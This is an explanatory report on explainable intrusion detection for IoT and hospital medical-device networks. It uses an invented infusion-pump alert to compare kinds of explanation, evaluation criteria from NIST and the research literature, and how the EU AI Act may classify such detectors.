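# Explainable intrusion detection for IoT and medical-device networks: what counts as an explanation and how to judge one

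## Intrusion detection in connected-device and hospital networks

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors the traffic on a network, or the activity on a single machine, and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Organisations use these systems to protect the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning networked devices such as sensors and cameras. The medical part of the IoT, called the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT), includes infusion pumps, patient monitors and wearable or implanted sensors. Older detectors follow rules written by people, while many recent ones use machine learning to learn from recorded traffic how to distinguish attacks from ordinary use. The more complex of these models produce alerts without giving reasons. Researchers and vendors have responded with detectors they call explainable, which provide some account of why an alert fired.

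Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2007 edition still stands because NIST never finished its 2012 draft revision and has since retired it. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), NIST's summary of the guide, distinguishes an IDS from an intrusion prevention system, which can also try to stop an attack. It also separates sensors, which monitor a network, from agents, which run on the machine they monitor. One of its four product classes, network behaviour analysis, looks for unusual traffic flows and is closely related to the machine-learning detectors discussed here.

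### From packets to an alert

Data crosses a network in packets, each made up of a header followed by content. The header holds the addresses of the sender and receiver, port numbers that identify the service, and a few control flags. A network sensor typically receives a copy of the packets that pass a switch or firewall, so it doesn't disturb the traffic. Software then groups the packets, either by connection or by device and time window, and computes a row of numbers for each group, such as packets per second, mean packet size, and the share of packets with a certain flag. This row is a flow record, and each number that the detector takes as input is a feature. The record leaves out the content, which keeps it small and makes it usable on encrypted traffic, but also means that a flow record from an infusion pump doesn't show the drug, the dose or the patient.

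One such pump, invented for this report, serves as the example throughout. It usually sends 5 packets a second. In one minute it sends 400 a second, or 24,000 in total, and contacts an unfamiliar address. Of those packets, 90% (21,600) are connection requests, called SYN packets after the flag a machine sets when it requests a connection under TCP, the protocol beneath much internet traffic. An ordinary connection opens with one request and then carries data, so a 90% share means the pump keeps requesting connections and sends almost nothing over them.

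The detector's model, *f*, turns the record, *x*, into a score *f(x)* between 0 and 1. The score is 0.95 for this minute, compared with 0.05 for the pump's normal traffic. The detector alerts whenever the score is above a chosen threshold, here 0.5. A lower threshold would catch fainter attacks but also flag more harmless records. A score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of an attack unless the builder has calibrated the model, that is, checked that about 95 in 100 records with that score are attacks. Even then, the figure holds only for traffic with a mix of attacks and harmless records similar to that used for calibration.

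The alert appears on a console, where an analyst, the security worker who reviews alerts, has to work out what caused it. Radack notes that an IDS's logs can be used to confirm the validity of alerts, and that many incidents are not malicious, as when a user mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong system. The three features in the pump's record are not enough to tell which of several causes is responsible. Malware on the pump could be flooding another machine with requests. A technician could have moved a server to a new address, with a bug making the pump retry without pause. Another machine could also be forging the pump's address.

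### Ways to recognise an attack

A signature-based detector compares traffic with patterns of known attacks. A rule that fires above a certain rate of SYN packets would catch the pump, and the rule itself would serve as the reason for the alert. But signatures are ineffective against attacks that nobody has yet described, as Siqueira, Batista and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Intrusion Detection Systems for Healthcare 5.0*.

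Anomaly-based detection uses a statistical model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. It can therefore flag a rate of 400 packets a second when the usual rate is 5, even if no one has seen the attack before. According to Siqueira and colleagues, this method often has a high false-positive rate (the share of harmless records that the detector flags) and a heavier computing load. In specification-based detection, engineers write down what a device may do, for example that a pump may contact only its own server, and any breach raises an alert.

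Intrusion detection systems can use machine learning in two ways. An anomaly detector can learn what normal traffic looks like from harmless records alone. A classifier learns from records already labelled as attack or harmless, so it works like a more flexible signature and is best at detecting attacks that resemble its training examples. The invented score of 0.95 could come from either kind of model.

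In *Intrusion detection system for IoMT in smart hospitals*, Fatima, Kashif and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies that used 11 datasets and reported accuracies of 98% to 99.9% among them. The most common models included XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and neural networks. The reviewers judged most of the systems poorly adapted to the energy and computing limits of medical devices.

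Accuracy is a poor guide to a detector's usefulness on these networks because attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 connected devices that each yield one record a minute, or 1.44 million records a day, and one attack accounts for ten of them. A detector that never alerts would be more than 99.999% accurate. A detector that catches all ten attack records but has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 1,450 alerts that day, and fewer than 1 in 100 would be real. Grouping repeated alerts from the same device shortens the list, but the analyst still spends most of the day on harmless traffic and needs a way to dismiss it quickly without also dismissing the attack.

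### What is particular to medical devices

Security staff can install a security agent on an office computer and keep its software up to date, but medical devices often allow neither. Their limited processing power, memory and battery life restrict ordinary security tools (Hentous, Merlino and colleagues, *AI-driven security solutions for IoMT devices*), and an implant may have to run for months or years without a new battery. Security software can be unsuitable even for a mains-powered device. NIST's guide *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* (O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) warns that conventional malware protection could impair a pump's operation. It adds that most wireless pumps contain a default maintenance passcode, which is a weakness until the hospital changes it.

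Updating is hard for a different reason. Hospitals keep equipment for 15 or 20 years, and patching an old device can disrupt care or void its safety certification. In *Slow security in a hospital doesn't stop attackers, it stops doctors* (Zorz, 2026), Evangelos Markatos, a professor at the University of Crete, says security teams usually protect the device's surroundings instead. They may cut the device off from the internet where they can, divide the network into segments separated by firewalls, and monitor traffic passively alongside an IDS. So much detection for medical devices works from flow records because the network is the only place a hospital can monitor without touching the device.

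Hospitals often fall short of that advice. SC Media's *Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* (2026) reports that Dahvid Schloss, who tests defences by attacking them, found that critical devices, including MRI machines, often shared a network with the guest Wi-Fi, and that patient data crossed it unencrypted. Hospitals also loosen some access controls deliberately. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium told Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, that ward workstations stay logged in for a whole shift, and that "break-glass" access lets clinicians open a record immediately and be audited afterwards. A detector that treats every unusual login as hostile will therefore raise false alarms during ordinary emergency care.

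Medical devices, which Zorz describes as "odd but predictable", are in one respect easier to monitor than office computers. A pump that steadily sends about 5 packets a second to the same server gives an anomaly detector a narrow range of normal behaviour to learn. But harmless events can fall outside that range. For example, pumps store a drug library, a list of drugs with dosing limits. When the hospital sends a new library to every pump, the update is harmless but rare enough to be statistically anomalous.

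Many IoT devices use MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol in which each device publishes short messages to a central server, the broker, and other programs subscribe to them. Since nearly every device then connects to the same broker, an analyst learns little from a message's destination and more from its timing and size. When a glucose sensor reports to a phone over Bluetooth, that link bypasses the hospital's wired network, so a network sensor at the switch captures only what the phone sends onward. The specialised wireless detectors that Radack describes analyse the wireless protocol itself and cannot identify suspicious activity in the higher-level protocols it carries.

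### Deciding whether to isolate a device

An analyst can take an office laptop off the network after an alert and examine it later. Disconnecting an infusion pump is riskier because it may be delivering a drug to a patient. A missed attack could let an intruder interfere with the pump and give the patient the wrong dose, a risk that O'Brien and colleagues name. A false alarm can also cause harm if the response removes a device or connection that care depends on.

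Both risks appear in a 2015 warning from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about Hospira's Symbiq infusion pumps. A security flaw could let an intruder change the dosage, although neither the FDA nor Hospira knew of any patient harmed by it. The FDA told hospitals to disconnect the pumps from their networks while they moved to another system. But HealthExec reported that staff would then have to update the drug library on each pump by hand, which the FDA called labour-intensive and prone to entry error.

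A later case shows how little analysts can establish from traffic alone. A security researcher gave the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) anomalous traffic from the Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor that was trying to reach an outside address fixed in its software. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports that CISA traced the address to a university with no connection to the manufacturer. Its analysts then read the firmware and found a function that fetched files from that address and copied them over the monitor's own, without checking their integrity or recording their versions. They concluded that this was very unlikely to be an update mechanism. When they connected a monitor to a simulated network with a fake patient, it immediately began sending patient data to the address through a port meant for printers.

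Team82, the research group of the security company Claroty, also examined the firmware and reached a different conclusion. According to Dark Reading, the group pointed out that Contec's operator manual tells hospitals to use the same address for their central management system. On that reading, the monitor has an insecure design that an attacker could exploit, but probably no hidden backdoor. The two interpretations differ about intent, but the device is dangerous under both. An IDS could have flagged the unfamiliar address on the first day, but interpreting it required the firmware, the address registry and the manual.

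In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the FDA told hospital staff to unplug a monitor and stop using it if it relied on remote monitoring. Otherwise, they could disconnect it from the network and keep it at the bedside. The agency also asked clinicians to check whether the vital signs on the screen matched the patient's actual condition, which someone analyzing network traffic cannot do. Contec's July 2025 patch removed all networking from the device.

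### Who is involved, and what each person asks

Markatos gave Zorz the example of a bedside monitor that a security analyst sees as a compromised device, but that may give the nurse the first warning that something is wrong with the patient. Siqueira and colleagues also list healthcare providers, system administrators and regulators among those who need to understand a detector's decisions. A guide that MITRE (2022), a non-profit research organisation, prepared for the FDA adds manufacturers and medical-device specialists. These groups would ask quite different questions about the invented pump.

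| Person | Question about the pump |
|---|---|
| Analyst | Is this an attack, and what in the traffic points to one? |
| Clinical engineer, who maintains the hospital's devices | Which pump is it, and could a fault or maintenance work produce this traffic? |
| Clinician | Is it treating a patient now, and what can replace it? |
| Manufacturer | Does the product ever behave like this by design, and in which software version? |
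| Auditor | Who decided what, when, and on what evidence? |

Most of the answers lie outside the flow record. The record identifies the pump by its network address, but the engineer needs to know which bed it is at. MITRE advises hospitals to keep an inventory that links each device's network address and switch port to its physical location, and to collect device logs that help to tell a malfunction from an attack. Inventories have gaps, and the doctoral research described in Eindhoven University of Technology's *Protecting our physical and digital safety in hospitals and connected cars* includes a classification method that helps to identify devices from the network. MITRE also suggests that hospitals get manufacturers to promise forensic help and loan equipment at the time of purchase. Hospitals should rehearse how they would answer the clinician's question about a replacement. One hospital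 planned to use paper charts if its electronic records failed, but the plan did not provide enough paper.

A hospital can also isolate a device partly or fully, and the reason for an alert helps staff choose a response. If the unfamiliar address accounts for most of the pump's score of 0.95, the hospital can block that address at the firewall and leave the pump connected to its own server while someone investigates. If the score comes mainly from the packet rate, and the engineer knows that a colleague moved a server that morning, the engineer can fix the problem by correcting a setting. If the analyst suspects that an intruder controls the pump, blocking one address is not enough, and the nurse has to find another pump before anyone disconnects this one.

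## Deciding what counts as an explanation

People call a detector "explainable" for at least four different reasons. To catch the pump that sent 400 packets a second, a hospital might use a transparent model, which staff can read for themselves, such as a rule that fires when a device sends more than 100 packets a second and more than half of them are connection requests. If the hospital runs a black-box model, one too complex for a person to follow, separate software can give a local explanation, an account of one output, by estimating which features pushed this minute's score up to 0.95. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, for example by ranking the features that move its scores most across all devices. The builder can also document the system's purpose, the data that went into it and who answers for its mistakes.

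Someone who can read a model can also trace a single record through it. A transparent model therefore provides both local and global explanations without extra work, as Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) note in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report. A black-box model needs post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model produces its output. These may explain single alerts but not the model as a whole, or the reverse.

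Documentation provides information about the system as a whole. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, specifies its contents in detail in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), which requires builders to state the system's purpose, each data source and its role, and the party liable for errors. An auditor could learn from this that the training data contained no infusion pumps, which an explanation of a single alert would be unlikely to reveal. Such documentation is little help to an analyst handling an alert. Yet Phillips and colleagues define an explanation broadly enough to cover both, as evidence or reasoning about a system's output or its process, and they include documentation in "process". A vendor could therefore ship a long manual, give no reason for any alert, and still claim to meet NIST's basic principle.

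The word "transparency" also has several meanings. ETSI uses it for an action that is open to inspection with nothing hidden, but notes that computer scientists also call a process transparent when it runs without the user noticing. In other standards work, it means telling the right people about a system's performance and limits. Transparency about how the model works is the most useful sense for judging a detector.

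### Three ways for a model to be transparent

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses of transparency. One is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The two-threshold rule for the pump easily meets this standard. Decision trees are less clear-cut, because a tree 12 yes-or-no questions deep can have 4,096 endpoints, but any one record passes through only 12 questions. Lipton therefore suggests separating the size of the whole model from the work needed for one output. An analyst with one alert needs only that record's path, while an auditor who wants to know how the tree would treat any pump needs the whole tree.

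Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Many intrusion detectors don't meet this standard because their inputs lack such a meaning. *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most common technique for feature extraction in the field is principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with a smaller number of weighted mixtures. An analyst could work out a linear model of three such mixtures on paper and still not know how a weight of 0.7 on "component 2" relates to a pump.

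This case also shows a disagreement about how the senses relate. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), the senses are nested, so every simulatable model is also decomposable. Lipton's definitions allow a model to be one without the other. They are more useful to a buyer because the two faults need different repairs. A model that can't be simulated needs to be smaller, and one that can't be decomposed needs meaningful features.

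Even meaningful inputs can have misleading weights. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Adding device type as a feature could likewise change the sign of a detector's weight on packet rate.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution, even on new data. No such guarantee exists for deep neural networks. This guarantee matters to a hospital that retrains its detector every month, but it doesn't explain the alert to the analyst.

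Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep tree. He asks anyone who claims interpretability to define it first. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by his three senses and describes interpretability as ill-defined. Its decision trees have a depth limit, which keeps them simulatable.

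### What people want to know when they ask why

A readable model may still fail to answer someone's question. Miller, a researcher in explainable AI, surveyed work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. *Explainable AI* (2017) reports the survey's main result, that why-questions are contrastive. They ask "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the event and Q is what the questioner expected, which often goes unspoken. This makes explaining easier, because the answer only has to cover the difference between P and Q and can leave out every cause they share.

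The analyst probably wants to know why the pump scored 0.95 this minute when it usually scores 0.05. The answer is a short list of differences: 400 packets a second instead of 5, a 90% share of connection requests, and a new address. The clinical engineer may instead ask why this pump raised an alert when the identical pump in the next bay did not. Answering that requires comparing the two pumps' records. But the analyst cannot learn from any account of the model why this is an attack rather than a retry bug, because the record is consistent with both.

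According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), Miller also found that people explain events by selecting a few causes, often with some bias, and that explaining is a social act. A good explanation therefore depends on who asked for it. The current international definition, in ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), describes explainability as the property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. An older ISO/IEC definition, which ETSI still quotes, requires only that the system express the important factors in a form that humans can understand. A chart of the model's top features could meet the older definition, but the newer one requires someone to name the audience and check whether it comprehends the reasons for the system's behaviour.

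Phillips and colleagues caution that people can find it easier to follow why a system did something than why it did not do something else. An explanation can follow this advice and still fit Miller's finding if it describes what the pump did and compares that with the norm, without a long account of the alert that did not occur.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. A plausible explanation may not be faithful at all. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and another describes the strategy in words. Its builders trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given. The output may sound like a sensible player's reasoning, but nothing in that training requires it to reflect how the first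 model chooses its actions.

The same could happen with the pump if every attack in the training data involved an unfamiliar address and the detector learned to alert on that alone. The post-hoc explanation might then be that 90% of the packets were connection requests, a classic sign of a flood. This is true of the traffic and would persuade most analysts, but the detector did not use it. The false explanation would cause trouble later, when the hospital moved its drug-library server and dozens of healthy pumps triggered alerts by contacting a new address. An analyst who knew the real reason for the first alert would recognise these at once as a side effect of the move.

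A faithful explanation can also be implausible, and useful for that reason. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who saw that the model treated asthma as lowering risk would object, and would be right not to use the model to decide whom to treat first.

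Standards writers disagree on whether an explanation must be faithful. Phillips and colleagues require it to reflect correctly the reason for the output or the system's process. They separate this from decision accuracy, since an explanation can misstate why a detector correctly flagged an attack, or correctly state why it raised a false alarm. A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft was less strict, counting either a rationale or a justification as an explanation. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification gives enough information to reach the same decision, whether or not the system used that information. Under that wording, the flood story about the pump would count as an explanation.

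For intrusion detection, NIST's stricter rule is better because analysts use the reason for one alert to decide how much to trust the next. A justification is still useful as evidence about the traffic, provided the console labels it as evidence and not as the model's reasoning. The ISO/IEC draft itself lists confirmation bias and excessive persuasion among its concerns about explanations.

### The published requirements

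NIST's report sets out four principles for systems meant to be explainable. The Explanation principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons, which under this principle need not be correct or intelligible. Meaningful requires that the intended recipients understand them, and Phillips and colleagues point out that what people find meaningful changes as they gain experience. Explanation Accuracy requires an explanation to faithfully reflect how the system produced its output. Knowledge Limits requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

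Phillips and colleagues use a bird classifier to illustrate two ways a system can exceed its knowledge limits. The classifier may be given an image of an apple, or a photograph of a bird too blurred to identify. In both cases it should not name a species. But an intrusion detector that gave no output for unfamiliar traffic would miss the new attacks that anomaly detection exists to catch. It should raise the alert and add that the record is unlike its training data. A high score cannot replace that warning, because a model can return 0.95 even for a record unlike anything in its training data.

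Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, wrote a more technical list. They treat an explanation as a set of numbers, one per feature, that describe how relevant each feature was to the output. Two of their six criteria apply to any field:

- Descriptive accuracy asks what happens to the score when the tester removes the features that the explanation ranks highest. In symbols, DA*ₖ*(*x*) is the model's score for the original class after the tester sets the *k* most relevant features of *x* to zero. The faster the score falls as *k* grows, the better the explanation. Zero is an awkward stand-in for "removed" in a flow record, where zero packets a second describes a silent pump.
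- Descriptive sparsity asks whether the explanation singles out a few features. The tester scales the relevance values to run from −1 to 1 and measures the share that lies within a distance *r* of zero, MAZ(*r*) = ∫ *h*(*x*) d*x* from −*r* to *r*, where *h* is their normalised histogram. In a sparse explanation most values crowd around zero. For one malicious Android app, one method left an analyst 14 features to examine and another left 2,048.

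They add four criteria for security work:

- Completeness means that the method returns a usable result for every possible input. An attacker could otherwise look for inputs that produce an empty explanation.
- Stability means that repeated runs on the same input agree. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the top *k* features from two runs, the measure is the size of their overlap divided by *k*, and it should be close to 1. Should one run on the pump's record put SYN share and packet rate on top, and the next SYN share and the new address, the overlap for *k* = 2 is only 0.5.
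- Efficiency means that the explanation arrives without delaying the expert's usual work. Warnecke and colleagues set no time limit because the work varies.
- Robustness means that an attacker cannot alter the input so as to disconnect the explanation from the prediction.

These six criteria are precise enough to test, but they cover only the relevance numbers. A method could meet all six and still give the analyst nothing more than "SYN share: 0.45". The criteria also don't cover knowledge limits.

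Neupane and colleagues surveyed explainable intrusion detection and found no agreed definition of explainability in the field and no standard way to measure it. They present most of their requirements as open problems. Explanations should suit particular stakeholders, resist tampering by attackers, avoid misleading readers, and not slow the detector down. They also describe a system built to five criteria: fidelity, understandability, sufficiency, low construction overhead and efficiency. They name developers, defence practitioners and investors as stakeholders. A hospital would have to add clinical engineers and clinicians, who may have to act on an alert without security training.

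### From an anomaly to its meaning

General lists like NIST's leave out a problem specific to network security. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine-learning detectors did well in research but were rarely used in operation. One of their answers was the "semantic gap" between a detector's results and what those results mean to the network's operator. When an anomaly detector flags unusual traffic, the operator needs to know what that traffic means for the network. Much of that depends on the site's own policies about what devices may do. For example, an outgoing connection that is routine for a laptop may break a site's rules for a pump.

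A faithful, stable attribution can still leave this gap. It may correctly show that the share of SYN packets contributed most to the score. An analyst who knows TCP can infer a flood of connection requests from that, but a clinical engineer probably can't. Neither can learn from the attribution whether the hospital permits the new address.

Neupane and colleagues recommend including the standard security goals in the definition of explainability: confidentiality, integrity (nobody alters data improperly) and availability. They describe an attempt by Islam and colleagues, who linked features to attack types and attack types to these goals, treating flooding as a threat to availability and port scanning as a threat to confidentiality. On a general network dataset with 78 features, their best model reached an F1 score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 99.68%. With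 22 features chosen using this security knowledge, the score was 99.32%. With only three inputs, one per goal, it fell to 93.84%. Security vocabulary is therefore more useful for explaining the model's reasons than for replacing its inputs. It can also be too coarse, since nobody could tell from "availability" alone which machine the pump is flooding.

### A checklist of seven requirements

Together these sources yield seven requirements for explaining an alert.

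| Requirement | What it demands | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A reason for the individual alert | Every alert carries its own reason, including odd cases | Phillips and colleagues (Explanation); Warnecke and colleagues (completeness) |
| 2. Understandable to a named user | The builder says who the reader is and checks that this reader understands | Phillips and colleagues (Meaningful); ISO/IEC; Neupane and colleagues; Warnecke and colleagues (sparsity) |
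| 3. Faithful | The reason reflects what the model computed, even under attack | Phillips and colleagues (Explanation Accuracy); Lipton; Warnecke and colleagues (descriptive accuracy, robustness) |
| 4. Stable | The reason survives a second run and a trivial change in the input | Warnecke and colleagues; Lipton |
| 5. Signals when the model is out of its depth | The alert carries a warning if the record is unlike the training data or the output is unreliable | Phillips and colleagues (Knowledge Limits) |
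| 6. Names security-relevant behaviour | The reason describes what the device did and which expectation it broke | Sommer and Paxson; Neupane and colleagues |
| 7. Arrives in time at an affordable cost | The explanation keeps up with the person who has to act | Warnecke and colleagues (efficiency); Neupane and colleagues; ETSI |

The first requirement is narrower than NIST's principle, which documentation alone could satisfy. The fourth is wider than Warnecke and colleagues' stability, which covers only repeated runs on an identical input. A method with no random element passes that test automatically, but it can still give a very different answer when the input barely changes. Lipton warns that moving one pixel may noticeably change a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. Similarly, an analyst who sees 400 packets a second in one minute and 401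 in the next should not get two unrelated reasons.

Requirements 2 and 3 are in tension. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate, detailed explanation may be useless to its audience, and that a clear, brief one may leave out most of the process. They cite the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits the reason for the warning but suits people who have to act quickly. A clinician deciding whether to fetch another pump needs a similarly brief explanation. The analyst needs more detail, so one alert may call for two explanations, both of which should be true to the model. Warnecke and colleagues likewise insist that explanations be both accurate and sparse, since a method can highlight very few features and still pick the wrong ones.

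A bigger dispute is over which kind of model to start from. Neupane and colleagues recommend black-box models with post-hoc explanations, arguing that intrusion detection needs the highest accuracy and that transparent models are usually less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects that trade-off as a general rule. The checklist applies to both kinds of model. In a transparent model, the explanation can be the calculation itself, whereas the builder of a black-box detector has to show by testing that the explanation matches the model.

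Computing time depends heavily on which records get an explanation. The invented hospital produces 1.44 million records and about 1,450 alerts a day. If each explanation takes a second, explaining every record would take 400 hours of computing per day, while explaining only the alerts would take about 24 minutes. Neupane and colleagues suggest this kind of selection. ETSI warns that a detailed record of every decision could overload a system, and asks builders to specify which events they log. If the system explains only alerts, a missed attack never triggers an explanation, but keeping the flow records for a while lets an investigator explain the miss afterwards.

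### Four explanations of the pump alert

Suppose the console could show any of four things for the pump. The first is the bare score, 0.95. The second is a global ranking of features across all traffic, with packet rate first, SYN share second and unfamiliar addresses third. The third is a local attribution, which starts from the pump's usual score of 0.05 and adds 0.45 for SYN share, 0.30 for packet rate and 0.15 for the new address to reach 0.95. The fourth is a sentence: "This pump sent 400 packets a second, against its usual 5; 90% were connection requests, and it contacted an address outside its normal pattern." Looking at these four outputs is enough to settle much of the checklist.

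| Requirement | Bare score | Global ranking | Local attribution | Sentence with norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reason for this alert | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Named user | No reason to understand | Builder or auditor | Trained analyst | Analyst or engineer |
| 3. Faithful | Nothing to test | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing |
| 4. Stable | Nothing to test | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing |
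| 5. Out of its depth | No | No | No | No |
| 6. Names behaviour | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| 7. Time and cost | Immediate | Computed in advance | Depends on the method | Cheap from a template |

The bare score is only an output, and it fails even NIST's undemanding first principle. The global ranking might help the builder notice that the model relies on something it shouldn't, but it would be the same for every alert that day. It could also mislead, because packet rate tops the ranking while SYN share contributed most to this score.

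The local attribution is the first candidate explanation specific to this pump. It implies a contrast, since the contributions account for the rise from 0.05 to 0.95, but it gives neither the observed values nor the normal ones. An analyst would have to open the flow record to learn that "packet rate: 0.30" refers to an observed rate of 400 against a normal rate of 5.

The sentence supplies the contrast that Miller's work calls for, and a clinical engineer could act on it. It is weak on requirement 3 because a template can fill in those facts for any unusual minute without using the model, in which case the sentence is a justification in the ISO/IEC draft's sense. To make it a reason, the builder has to choose the facts with a tested attribution method or use a model whose rules include them. Small changes in wording also matter. "The pump flooded an unfamiliar address" reads better, but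 the record does not show that the connection requests went to that address.

None of the four indicates that the detector might be unreliable for this pump. A fuller alert could keep the sentence and add that SYN share raised the score most and that the training data contained no pumps of this model. It could also prompt the analyst to ask the clinical engineer about recent maintenance.

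## Finding out what the law requires

Most intrusion detectors don't legally have to be explainable, though papers and product pages often present explainability as a legal requirement. The laws that matter to hospitals and device makers in the EU and the US mainly require logs and incident reports, which an organisation can produce without knowing how its model works. Two EU laws require more. From August 2028, the AI Act will require that staff can interpret the output of certain detectors built into medical devices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to an explanation when a machine alone makes a serious decision about them, which an intrusion detector seldom does.

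Much of the confusion comes from treating three duties as one: logging an alert, reporting the cause of an incident and explaining the model. For the pump that sent 400 packets a second and scored 0.95, a hospital fulfils a duty to log by recording the time, the device, the score and what the analyst did next. It fulfils a duty to report a cause by telling an authority that, say, malware got in through the pump's maintenance account. A duty to explain the model would require it to say why the detector gave this record 0.95, for example because of its 90% share of connection requests. The hospital can do any one of these without the others. An investigator may trace the malware from the pump's firmware without looking at the model, and even a perfect explanation of the score would not reveal the malware.

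### How the AI Act classifies a detector

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts most of its duties on the provider, who develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. A hospital that buys a detector is a deployer, but if it trains its own it can also become a provider, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supply for own use (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up text of the law).

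*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives as one reason for the law that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, for example in hiring or public benefits. The law's duties on logging, interpretable output and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, so this reason does not imply a general right to explanations.

A system can become high-risk through its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* sets out two conditions for the product route. The AI system must be a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. That product must also need a conformity assessment by a third party, usually an independent certifier called a notified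 body.

The Act's requirements for an intrusion detector depend almost entirely on whether it is a "safety component". The original Act defined this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps both parts of the definition and specifies that a component has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce harm to people or property. It also exempts AI used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as convenience, automation or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety, but it does not list cybersecurity among the exempt purposes.

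A detector can therefore qualify because of what its maker intends it to do, or because of what happens when it goes wrong. The amendment narrowed the first test and barely changed the second.

### A detector on the hospital network

Suppose a hospital buys a detector that watches traffic at its switches and sends alerts to an analyst. The closest official example is AI that monitors the communication networks of energy grids solely for cybersecurity, which the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists as not high-risk. Such a system finds anomalous traffic, alerts security staff, and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. The exclusion comes from recital 55 of the Act, under which components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. They guide its interpretation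 but create no duties themselves.

The same page classes a different anomaly detector as high-risk because it looks for anomalies in grid operating data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown. Both systems could use the same algorithm, but they differ in their purpose and how close they are to physical control. The distinction isn't sharp, though, since the Commission's list of excluded systems further down includes one that detects anomalies in grid data so that a human operator can check them.

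Hospitals don't need this exclusion, because the AI Act's critical-infrastructure category doesn't include healthcare. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and only where the state has designated the organisation using the AI as a critical entity. A hospital may be a critical entity under other EU law and still fall outside this part of the AI Act.

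The product route doesn't cover this detector either. It has no medical purpose, so it is not a medical device, and a general network monitor from an unrelated vendor is hard to describe as a component of a pump. The hospital and vendor do have one relevant duty under the AI Act, to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. The July amendment softened this duty, which no longer requires any particular level of knowledge.

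A vendor can lose this position through what it sells or how it advertises it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the product route to software sold separately from the device, including add-ons and remote services. A monitoring service that a pump manufacturer sells as part of its pump's protection could therefore be a safety component, even if the software runs in a data centre. Sales material counts as evidence of intended purpose, so a vendor that advertises its detector as preventing overdoses will find it harder to argue that the product is only about cybersecurity.

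Annex III also includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of workers. Some detectors score each user's logins to find stolen accounts or dishonest insiders. Using these scores to catch an intruder is ordinary security work, but if the vendor also offers them to managers for assessing nurses, the system is more likely to fall into the employment category, and the people it scores may gain a right to an explanation.

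### A detector inside an infusion pump

If the manufacturer builds the detector into the pump, the detector can be a safety component. Under paragraph 38 of the Commission's draft guidelines, this applies to a component intended for cybersecurity if its failure or malfunction could endanger people. According to footnote 3, Recital 55's exclusion of components used solely for cybersecurity applies only to critical infrastructure, so it doesn't cover an infusion pump, which falls under the product route.

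The guidelines count false positives and false negatives as malfunctions. They define endangerment as an increase in hazard, for example when an AI system puts a product into an unsafe state, leaves it in one, or blocks a protective response. The danger has to be more than theoretical in the setting where people use the product. How these definitions apply to a detector depends on what it is allowed to do.

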